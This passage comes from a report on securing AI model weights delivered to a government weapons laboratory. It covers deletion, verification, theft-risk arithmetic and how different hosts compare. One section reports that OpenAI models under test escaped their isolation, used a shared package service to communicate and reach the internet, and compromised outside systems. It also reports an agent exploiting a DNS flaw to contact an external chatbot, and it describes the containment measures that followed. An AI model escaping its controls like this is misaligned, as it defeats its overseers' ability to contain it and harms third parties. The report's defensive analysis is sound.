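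**Physical destruction** is slower but depends on fewer assumptions. A degausser uses a strong magnetic field to wipe tapes and magnetic disks, but it has no effect on solid-state drives, which have to be ground into very small pieces.

### Rules for classified media

NIST's guide covers ordinary federal data. Classified systems follow the NSA's own sanitization manual and the rules of the department that runs them. For solid-state drives, the NSA generally accepts only destruction, for example by grinding them into particles no larger than two millimeters. It does not allow a drive to be released from classified control by overwriting it.

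The Energy Department's rules share this aim, requiring staff to use approved equipment and to destroy classified material so thoroughly that nobody can recover the information. The rules normally also require a witness and a written record for the most sensitive items, which the department tracks individually.

Staff treat any drive from a classified system as classified, so these rules normally prevent the laboratory from returning it to the developer. Even if the drive held only o3, a reviewer would have to rule out stray weapons data in areas that ordinary commands can't reach. Destroying the drive is cheaper and safer. Hardware suppliers are used to this, and HPE, which built Venado, sells a service that lets customers keep failed drives instead of sending them back. The laboratory could still return a delivery drive to OpenAI if staff had connected it only to an unclassified staging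 machine.

Rules for classified media do much less to make a laboratory delete weights. They control what happens to a drive before it stops being protected, so a laboratory could leave o3 on an old drive in a locked vault for 20 years and comply with all of them. Keeping weapons data that long is often sensible, but for a developer, keeping the model means 20 more years in which an insider could take the drive, with no benefit to anyone.

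### Versions trained on classified data

If Los Alamos has retrained o3 on weapons data, OpenAI probably can't inspect the resulting model or take it back, because US law controls nuclear weapons information no matter who produced it.

OpenAI would still want the laboratory to delete them. Retraining usually changes each weight only slightly, so the new version can do nearly everything the original could. Suppose that one weight was 0.70 in the original and retraining raised it to 0.72. If the laboratory deletes the original but keeps the retrained model, a thief gets a model about as valuable as the one OpenAI delivered. If it also keeps a record of the changes, anyone with both files can recover the original exactly:

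0.72 − 0.02 = 0.70

The laboratory may have good reasons to refuse to delete the weights. It paid for the training, it may need the model to reproduce a published result, and federal rules on keeping records may cover some of the material.

The neatest solution is for the laboratory to store its changes in a separate add-on file from the start. When the agreement ends, it deletes OpenAI's original weights and keeps the add-on, which is of little use without them. OpenAI would not need to see the classified file, and the laboratory could use it again if it later licensed the same model. In the meantime, the laboratory would have to guard the small file closely. If the laboratory retrains all the weights instead, the two sides have to agree beforehand whether it may keep the retrained weights, for how long, and whether anyone may run them.

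### What each kind of proof is worth

A certificate of destruction is a signed statement that someone sanitized a particular item. NIST's sample form has fields for the serial number, the method, the tool, how staff checked the result, and who did the work and when. The certificate makes a named person answerable for the claim, but it doesn't prove that the claim is true, that the drive ever held the weights, or that the list of drives was complete. The Pentagon similarly told its contractors to certify that they had removed Anthropic's products.

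Witnessed destruction is better evidence. If a witness checks a drive's serial number and then watches the drive go into the grinder, that drive is certainly gone. The witness can first have staff calculate the fingerprint of the file on the drive to confirm that it is the model. But someone could have copied the drive earlier. At Los Alamos the witness would need a clearance, so OpenAI would have to send one of its cleared researchers or rely on a federal official from outside the team that runs Venado.

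An audit is the only one of these that looks for copies missing from the inventory. Auditors compare the inventory with backup logs, key records, drive purchases and repair tickets, and search the remaining storage for files with the model's fingerprint. In the worked example, a good auditor would probably have found the first week's backup in the logs. But the search is easy to evade, because compressing or re-encrypting a file changes its fingerprint. And if an administrator has hidden a copy and can edit the logs, the auditors may find nothing.

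Computer scientists have designed a stricter test for a single machine, called a proof of secure erasure. Suppose the machine can store exactly 20 terabytes. An auditor fills it with 20 terabytes of random numbers and then asks for all of them back. If the machine returns every one, it had no room left for the weights. The test doesn't prove erasure if the machine has a hidden drive or can fetch the numbers from somewhere else. It is also impractical for shared storage that is full of other people's work.

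No test can show that there isn't another copy of the weights somewhere. A matching fingerprint proves that a file is present, but a search can miss a copy or not cover the place where it is stored. If someone stole a copy before the deletion, they would still have the model even if every deletion certificate were accurate. A developer therefore has to rely mostly on records from before the deletion, especially those of who read the weights and how much data left the machine.

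Deletion is still worth the effort because it stops the risk from growing. An unused model gets less attention each year as the people who installed it leave and the passwords and seals age.

### What to agree before installation

The developer and the laboratory have to make the most important decisions before the first file arrives. They should encrypt the weights with a key used only for that model before anyone writes them to the laboratory's storage, and give any machine that needs a readable copy its own removable drives. They should exclude the weights from automatic snapshots and backups, and either switch off saved memory files on the processors that run the model or send those files to a drive on the list.

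Someone should keep the inventory up to date. If staff record each copy when they make it, the final list takes an afternoon to check, whereas reconstructing it years later would depend on the memory of people who may have left. The list should include keys as well as copies, and it is itself sensitive because a thief could use it to find them.

The agreement should say what triggers deletion. The end of the contract should be one trigger, and each update should be another, because it leaves an old model behind. If OpenAI has replaced o3 on Venado, the laboratory should have deleted the old weights once staff were satisfied with the new ones, or recorded a reason for keeping them. It is unknown whether OpenAI has replaced o3 or, if so, what the laboratory did with the old weights.

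Two deadlines are better than one because the laboratory can stop a model and destroy its keys within a few days, but may reasonably need months to destroy drives and tapes. The Pentagon set one deadline for everything, and it slipped from 180 days after the first memo to 208. If a court case or a records rule requires the laboratory to keep a copy, the laboratory should encrypt it, store it offline, split its key between two offices, and tell the developer that the copy exists.

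The developer should ask for witnessed destruction of the keys, certificates for every drive that held readable weights, and an audit by someone who doesn't report to the machine's administrators. The laboratory can provide an unclassified summary of the audit without revealing how its network is arranged.

The agreement should also cover a copy that turns up later. The laboratory should report it promptly, destroy it and correct the certificate. Honest mistakes should carry no penalty, because otherwise an archivist who finds an old tape has a reason to keep quiet.

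## Judging whether a government host is safer than a company data center

Until someone deletes it, the copy of o3 at Los Alamos adds to the total risk of theft, even if it is well guarded. Sending it there may therefore not have made the model safer overall, although Venado may well protect the weights better than OpenAI's own data centers do.

### What a second copy does to the risk

Suppose that the chance of someone stealing the weights in a given year is 3% at the company and 1% at the laboratory. The figures are invented, since nobody has the data for real ones. If the two thefts are independent, the chance of at least one is

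1 − (0.97 × 0.99) = 3.97%

The laboratory is three times as safe as the company, but adding a copy there raises the total risk by almost a third. The risk falls to 1% only if the company moves the weights to the laboratory and keeps no copy.

| Who holds the weights | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|
| Company only | 3% |
| Company and one laboratory | 3.97% |
| Company and five such laboratories | 7.75% |
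| Laboratory only | 1% |

OpenAI can't choose the last row for a model it sells, because it needs the weights in its own data centers to serve customers. The last row applies to a version that exists nowhere else, such as one that Los Alamos has retrained on weapons data.

A second copy could still lower the total risk if the arrangement also made the company safer, for example by having government specialists help OpenAI defend its own systems. With these figures, the company's risk would have to fall from 3% to about 2% just to offset the laboratory's 1%. It is unknown whether the agreement with Los Alamos includes any such help.

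Some of the best-known leaks of weights came from copies that a developer had given to someone else. In 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and the weights were on public file-sharing networks about a week later. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and the company's chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer. These leaks are good evidence that a developer should consider how many others hold copies of its weights, though they are weak evidence about Los Alamos because the recipients had nothing like a weapons laboratory's security.

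### When both sites depend on the same suppliers

The two risks are not fully independent. Venado and many of the data centers OpenAI uses run on Nvidia chips, so a flaw in Nvidia's low-level software could expose both copies of the weights. Microsoft, which supplies OpenAI with computing, also took part in the Venado deployment.

Whether thefts at the laboratory and the company coincide hardly changes the total risk of theft. A thief needs only one copy, so the relevant figure is the chance of at least one theft. That chance would be 3% if every theft at the laboratory coincided with one at the company, and 4% if the two never coincided.

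Shared suppliers matter much more for sabotage. Suppose an attack through a shared supplier accounts for half a percentage point of the risk at each site. The chance of losing both copies in the same year then rises from 0.03% to about 0.5%, so a developer that relied on one site as a backup for the other would be much less safe than it thought. Such an attack also gets past the air gap, because the laboratory installs the compromised part or update itself.

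### Why an old model adds less

The calculation so far treats every theft as equally harmful. Suppose instead that losing the company's newest model would do 100 units of harm and losing o3 would do 10. A thief who breaks into the company takes both, for 100 units in total. The expected harm each year is then

company alone: 3% × 100 = 3 units

added by the laboratory: 0.97 × 1% × 10 ≈ 0.1 units

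The laboratory's copy now adds about 3% to the expected harm, whereas before it added almost a third to the risk. The second line includes only years in which the company's copy is safe, because a thief who already has everything gains little from a second copy of o3.

This is roughly the position at the end of 2026 if Venado still runs o3. The most valuable models may never reach a government host. Thiergart and colleagues designed their SL5 draft mainly for an AI company close to automating its own research, and they expect such a company to get a growing share of a model's value from internal use. Delivering an older model to a laboratory does not protect the models that the company keeps for itself.

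The discount doesn't apply if OpenAI delivers its newest model on the day of release, or if the model is a version retrained on weapons data.

### What a weapons laboratory does better

Venado's clearest advantage is against remote hackers, because it doesn't have to accept requests from the internet as OpenAI's commercial service does. Armed guards, controlled buildings and government clearances also make it harder for a foreign intelligence service to get an agent near the machine.

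The laboratory also has access to counterintelligence officers, who can act on secret information about which intelligence services are targeting its staff. A company usually learns this only if the government tells it. Gekker and colleagues argue that AI companies face state threats that no company can handle alone. They propose that the government share classified threat intelligence with the companies, help them vet people with access to sensitive AI, and invest in protections that a company can't justify commercially. A weapons laboratory already has some version of all three.

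### What it probably does worse

Fixing software flaws is slower on a closed network. A cloud company can install an urgent fix on thousands of servers within hours. On an air-gapped machine, staff have to bring the fix in, inspect it and test it, and may have to wait for a long simulation to finish. Until then, anyone already inside could exploit the flaw.

Many people may have access to Venado, because researchers at three laboratories share it. An intruder or a dishonest employee could start an attack from any of their accounts. Venado is also aging, and Los Alamos has to keep using its chips until it replaces the machine, whereas a company can move its best model to newer chips with better protection.

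NNSA's basic security management has been uneven too. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2022) found that the agency and its contractors had not fully carried out six fundamental practices for managing risk, starting with deciding who is responsible for what. The gaps extended to the computers in its factories and in nuclear weapons. The audit predates Venado, and NNSA may have closed the gaps since, but it is a good reason not to assume that a nuclear agency handles basic security well.

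Secrecy limits outside scrutiny, but the Department of Energy has an office that inspects its sites, enforces its rules and publishes some unclassified reports. That office is independent of Los Alamos but not of the department, so GAO audits and congressional hearings are still important. OpenAI may have the least information of all, since it learns what inspectors found only if the government tells it.

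### The SharePoint intrusion of July 2025

Two months after OpenAI delivered o3, hackers broke into NNSA through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for storing and sharing documents. The agency was one of hundreds of organizations affected. Microsoft said three Chinese groups had been exploiting the flaws since at least July 7 (Salem, 2025, *Chinese hackers breach NNSA software, Microsoft says*).

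NNSA has not named the networks that the hackers reached. Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack* (2025) cited a person with knowledge of the attack, who said that no sensitive or classified information was known to have been compromised. The hackers came in over the internet, so they almost certainly reached only unclassified systems, at least at first.

They also got into the Kansas City National Security Campus, which makes about 80% of the non-nuclear parts in US nuclear weapons. ExecutiveBiz's *Foreign Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws to Breach US Nuclear Weapons Plant* describes a breach of the plant's IT systems, but specialists thought its production systems were probably air-gapped.

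Most of the dates suggest that slow patching did not cause the intrusion. The Energy Department said the attack began to affect it on July 18, a day before Microsoft released its fixes, according to Slashdot's *Foreign Hackers Breached a US Nuclear Weapons Plant Via SharePoint Flaws*, so there was no fix to install yet. Slashdot dates the Kansas City intrusion to August, which would be much more embarrassing because it was after the fixes were out, but it also reports that NSA staff were already on site by early August, so July is more likely.

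The department said the damage was small because of its "widespread use of the Microsoft M365 cloud and very capable cybersecurity systems". The flaws affected only servers that organizations ran on their own premises. A commercially run cloud was therefore safer than machines the government ran itself. This case counts somewhat against government hosting, although an office document server is a poor stand-in for a classified supercomputer.

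An earlier attack was similar. In December 2020 a person familiar with the matter told Fortune (2020) that suspected Russian hackers had got into NNSA's unclassified systems as part of a much larger campaign.

Both incidents fit the view that separating classified networks from the internet works well, but they don't prove it, because the government might have missed a breach of a classified network or kept it secret. They are a more direct warning about Vision, the laboratory's planned machine for unclassified research. A developer that sends weights there should expect capable foreign hackers to reach neighboring systems occasionally.

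### What Mythos found in classified systems

Two accounts that emerged in June 2026 describe tests in which Anthropic's Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking skills, looked for weaknesses in classified US systems. The accounts differ a lot on how bad the results were.

The milder account comes from a US official who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press. The official said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had run the tests together and that Mythos had identified vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours. The official added that this did not mean Mythos could exploit them in that time (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*).

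Senator Mark Warner gave a more alarming, secondhand account at a Senate hearing on June 11. He said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and named General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA and US Cyber Command, as his source. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

Finding a flaw in a system is different from using it to break in. Warner may have had a fuller briefing than the official was willing to give a reporter, or he may have condensed a technical result into a striking sentence. The official's account is safer to rely on because the official explicitly drew this distinction and made the smaller claim.

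Even that version is bad news for a host that relies on its air gap. Neither account explains where Mythos started. If the testers started it inside each network, as testers often do, the results are little evidence of how hard it is to break in from outside. They suggest that someone already inside, such as a dishonest employee with an ordinary account, could use a similar model to become an administrator. It is also unknown whether the tests included any Energy Department system.

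Attackers won't need Mythos itself to find and exploit flaws. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives wrote to the government that Mythos models were "quite good" at this but "not uniquely good", according to the same Associated Press story. They were arguing against restrictions on Anthropic's models, so they had a reason to play down the difference. But if they were even roughly right, slow patching has become much more dangerous since Venado joined its classified network, because a three-month delay in installing a fix mattered less when finding the flaw took an expert weeks.

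The same tools help defenders. The NSA has reportedly used Mythos to scan its own systems for weaknesses (eWeek, *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*). A laboratory that tests itself this way could become safer if it quickly repairs what it finds, but if it only runs the tests, it also has to protect the resulting list of its weak points.

### How well companies protected weights in late 2026

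Claims about the security of AI companies go out of date quickly. Belfield wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (September 2024) that no company met SL3, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Thiergart guessed in an undated talk that most leading companies were between SL2 and SL3. There appears to be no public assessment from late 2026 that places any named company on RAND's scale.

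The companies have published commitments instead. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes practices that include encrypting weights in storage and in transit, multifactor login and approval by more than one person, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights, the same kind of control that the SL5 draft relies on. It did not expect its protections at the time to stop the most capable states.

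Outside checks on these commitments are fairly weak. Blockport reports that OpenAI's controls align with ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type II, which auditors use to check that a company has sensible controls and follows them over time. Neither is designed to test whether a foreign intelligence service could steal the weights. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked better methods for auditing AI companies seventh in importance, and specifications for top-tier attack tests second in cost-effectiveness. Some of the paper's contributors work for Irregular, which sells such tests, a conflict of interest the paper discloses. The specifications still seem needed, because a developer and a laboratory currently have no common test for comparing their security.

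No theft of a leading model's weights from its developer's own systems appears to have become public, but companies have had other security breaches. Linwei Ding took chip and software designs from Google. In early 2023 a hacker took details of OpenAI's technology from its internal messaging, though not from the systems where it builds its models. In April 2026 unauthorized users reached Mythos through a contractor, according to the OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026). Unauthorized use of a model is much less serious than theft of its weights, but the incident shows that a company's security also depends on its contractors.

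The most revealing case involved AI models rather than a human thief. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its own models' hacking skills, with some safeguards turned down for the purpose. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that they then compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

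日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a summary in Japanese, explains that the models wrote files to an internal service that supplied software packages. Agents that were meant to be separate used the service as a message board and reached the internet through it. OpenAI's response received more outside scrutiny than a government host would normally allow. The security company CrowdStrike advised on the investigation, and two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own reports.

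OpenAI then rebuilt much of its research environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, reports that the company had removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges, which are permissions an account has all the time. It had also designed its networks so that a single break-in would not be enough to reach the internet. Many research workloads were still on hold because they did not yet meet the new standard.

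OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, gives a fuller account. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without an internet connection and has its strongest models continually try to break out. A central control system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

These changes are mainly meant to prevent models from escaping rather than to prevent theft. Some also make theft harder, since an intruder who steals an employee's login can do less if the account has fewer standing permissions. But the 35-second halt wouldn't stop an administrator from copying a file, because copying doesn't require the model to be running.

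One incident gives some idea of how fast OpenAI responds. On September 20, an agent in training found a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system caught this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the job, according to 日本時事新聞. Very little data can escape by that route, but two and a half hours is long enough to copy a one-terabyte model over an open one-gigabit-per-second link.

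OpenAI also isolates its models less strictly after training. Employees use new models in their daily work before release, and at that stage the models can reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code. OpenAI monitors all of this use, but a company network has far more routes to the outside than Venado's, and they are hard to close while the company is building products and serving customers.

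Venado is probably better protected than a company data center against hackers coming over the internet. There is no good public evidence that either is better protected against an administrator who wants to copy the weights. OpenAI has described its recent failures in some detail, while the government has disclosed almost nothing about Venado, so comparing the number of known incidents would be unfair to the company.

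### Classified commercial clouds

A government can get many of the same physical protections without running the machine itself. Amazon and Microsoft have operated cloud regions for classified work for years. Constantin reports that in the arrangement CoreWeave and Leidos announced in July 2026, CoreWeave supplies the AI platform and Leidos handles accreditation, secure architecture and cyber operations. Professionals maintain the hardware and can bring in newer chips as they become available.

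A shared cloud can also mean fewer copies of the weights. If five agencies each installed a model on their own machine, at a 1% annual risk of theft each, the total risk including the company's own 3% would be 7.75%. If all five used one cloud region with a risk of 2%, the total would be

1 − (0.97 × 0.98) = 4.94%

The cloud gives a better result even though it is twice as risky as any one of the government machines. However, a single break-in or outage could affect all five agencies.

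The arrangement also adds companies whose staff might be able to reach the weights, so a developer should ask who maintains the cloud as well as who owns it. Until July 2025, for example, Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain some of the Pentagon's cloud systems, supervised by American escorts who often knew less about the technology than the engineers did. Those systems held sensitive but unclassified data, and Microsoft ended the practice soon after the press reported it.

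The table compares the three kinds of host. Many entries are inferences from how such systems usually work, not published facts about a particular site.

| | Government supercomputer | Classified commercial cloud | Company data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack over the internet | Very hard because of the air gap | Very hard if the region has no outside connection | The main danger, since the service has to stay online |
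| Copying by staff | Government clearances; administrators may still be able to read the weights | Government clearances, but staff from several companies | Private vetting; depends on how few people have access |
| Software fixes | Slow | Probably faster | Fastest |
| New hardware | Every few years | As the provider buys it | Usually first |
| Outside scrutiny | Federal inspectors and auditors; mostly secret | Government accreditors; mostly secret | Private auditors; some published investigations |
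| What the developer can check | What the host agrees to show | Depends on the contract | Almost everything |

For most government work with a commercial model, the classified cloud is probably the best compromise. A laboratory has a stronger reason to hold the weights itself when it wants to retrain the model on its own secrets, or when it can't let a supplier decide whether the model stays available.

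### Moving frontier development to government-secured sites

Some proposals go much further than delivering a copy of the weights. Belfield suggested in 2024 that the United States and its allies form a partnership with AI companies and concentrate their largest training runs at heavily secured facilities. The partnership would begin with a pilot project, grow as results came in and eventually absorb the remaining projects. He argued that a joint effort could be more secure, more legitimate and less prone to misuse than one run by a big technology company or a single state.

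The 1% row of the first table could become realistic here, because the secured site would hold the only copy. This arrangement works best for a model that its developers use for research and don't sell. Once the partners wanted to offer the model to the public, they would need copies in ordinary data centers, and most of the benefit would disappear.

An obvious objection to a government host is the size of the computer needed. Belfield expected that a leading training run in 2030 could need tens of millions of chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100, and five gigawatts of power. Venado has 2,560 chips of about that generation, so even ten million would be nearly 4,000 times as many. No weapons laboratory has guarded a computer that large. The government would have to build or take over something much more like a company's largest data centers, and hire many of the same people to run it.

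Storing all the models in one place also makes a successful theft far worse. Suppose five companies each have one leading model and a 3% annual risk of theft. Together they lose an average of 0.15 models a year. At a shared site with a 1% annual risk, a theft would take all five models, but the average loss would fall to 0.05 models a year. If the more valuable target attracted enough extra attackers to raise the site's risk to 3%, the average loss would return to 0.15, and each theft would still take all five models.

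A government that controls the only site for training frontier models also has great power over who may build and use them, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that the US government might use that power. Bringing in allies could make the project more legitimate, but it would also give access to officials and engineers from several more countries. Many leading AI researchers are not US citizens and would struggle to get a clearance, so the project might lose some of the people it most needs.

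A less drastic approach is to extend government protection to the companies. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that companies may need classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements or new legal powers to vet their staff well enough for SL5. Such help would directly lower the company's 3% risk, which is most of the total in the invented example. Cutting it to 2% would reduce the total by slightly more than eliminating the laboratory's risk. Protecting the companies also protects the newest models, which a government host may not receive for months, if ever.

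### Checklist for a particular host

A developer or an official can learn more by asking specific questions about a government host than from general claims about government or company security. They should ask the same questions about the company's own data center so that they can compare the two.

- Will this be an additional copy or the only one? If it is additional, does the arrangement also make the developer's own site safer?
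- What would a thief get here that they couldn't get elsewhere? An old commercial model calls for less protection than a new one or a version trained on secret data.
- Does the machine run on a classified network with no outside connection, or on an unclassified one like those that hackers reached in 2020 and 2025?
- How many people could read the weights today, including supplier and cloud staff? How many more can run their own programs on the same machine?
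- How long did the last urgent software fix take, from its release to its installation on this machine? The slowest case in the past year is more useful than the average.
- When did someone last try to steal a dummy file the size of the weights, starting from an ordinary user's account and using a current AI model? How far did they get, and which of the flaws they found are still open?
- What could the model itself reach if it ran code? Shared services deserve special attention, because OpenAI's models escaped through one.
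- Which suppliers of chips, software and maintenance does the host share with the developer, and would one bad update affect both?
- Who from outside the operating organization has inspected the protection of the weights in particular, and may the developer read the findings?
- Could the host still protect the model if the developer delivered a much more capable one next year? If not, the developer should settle the upgrade before the delivery.
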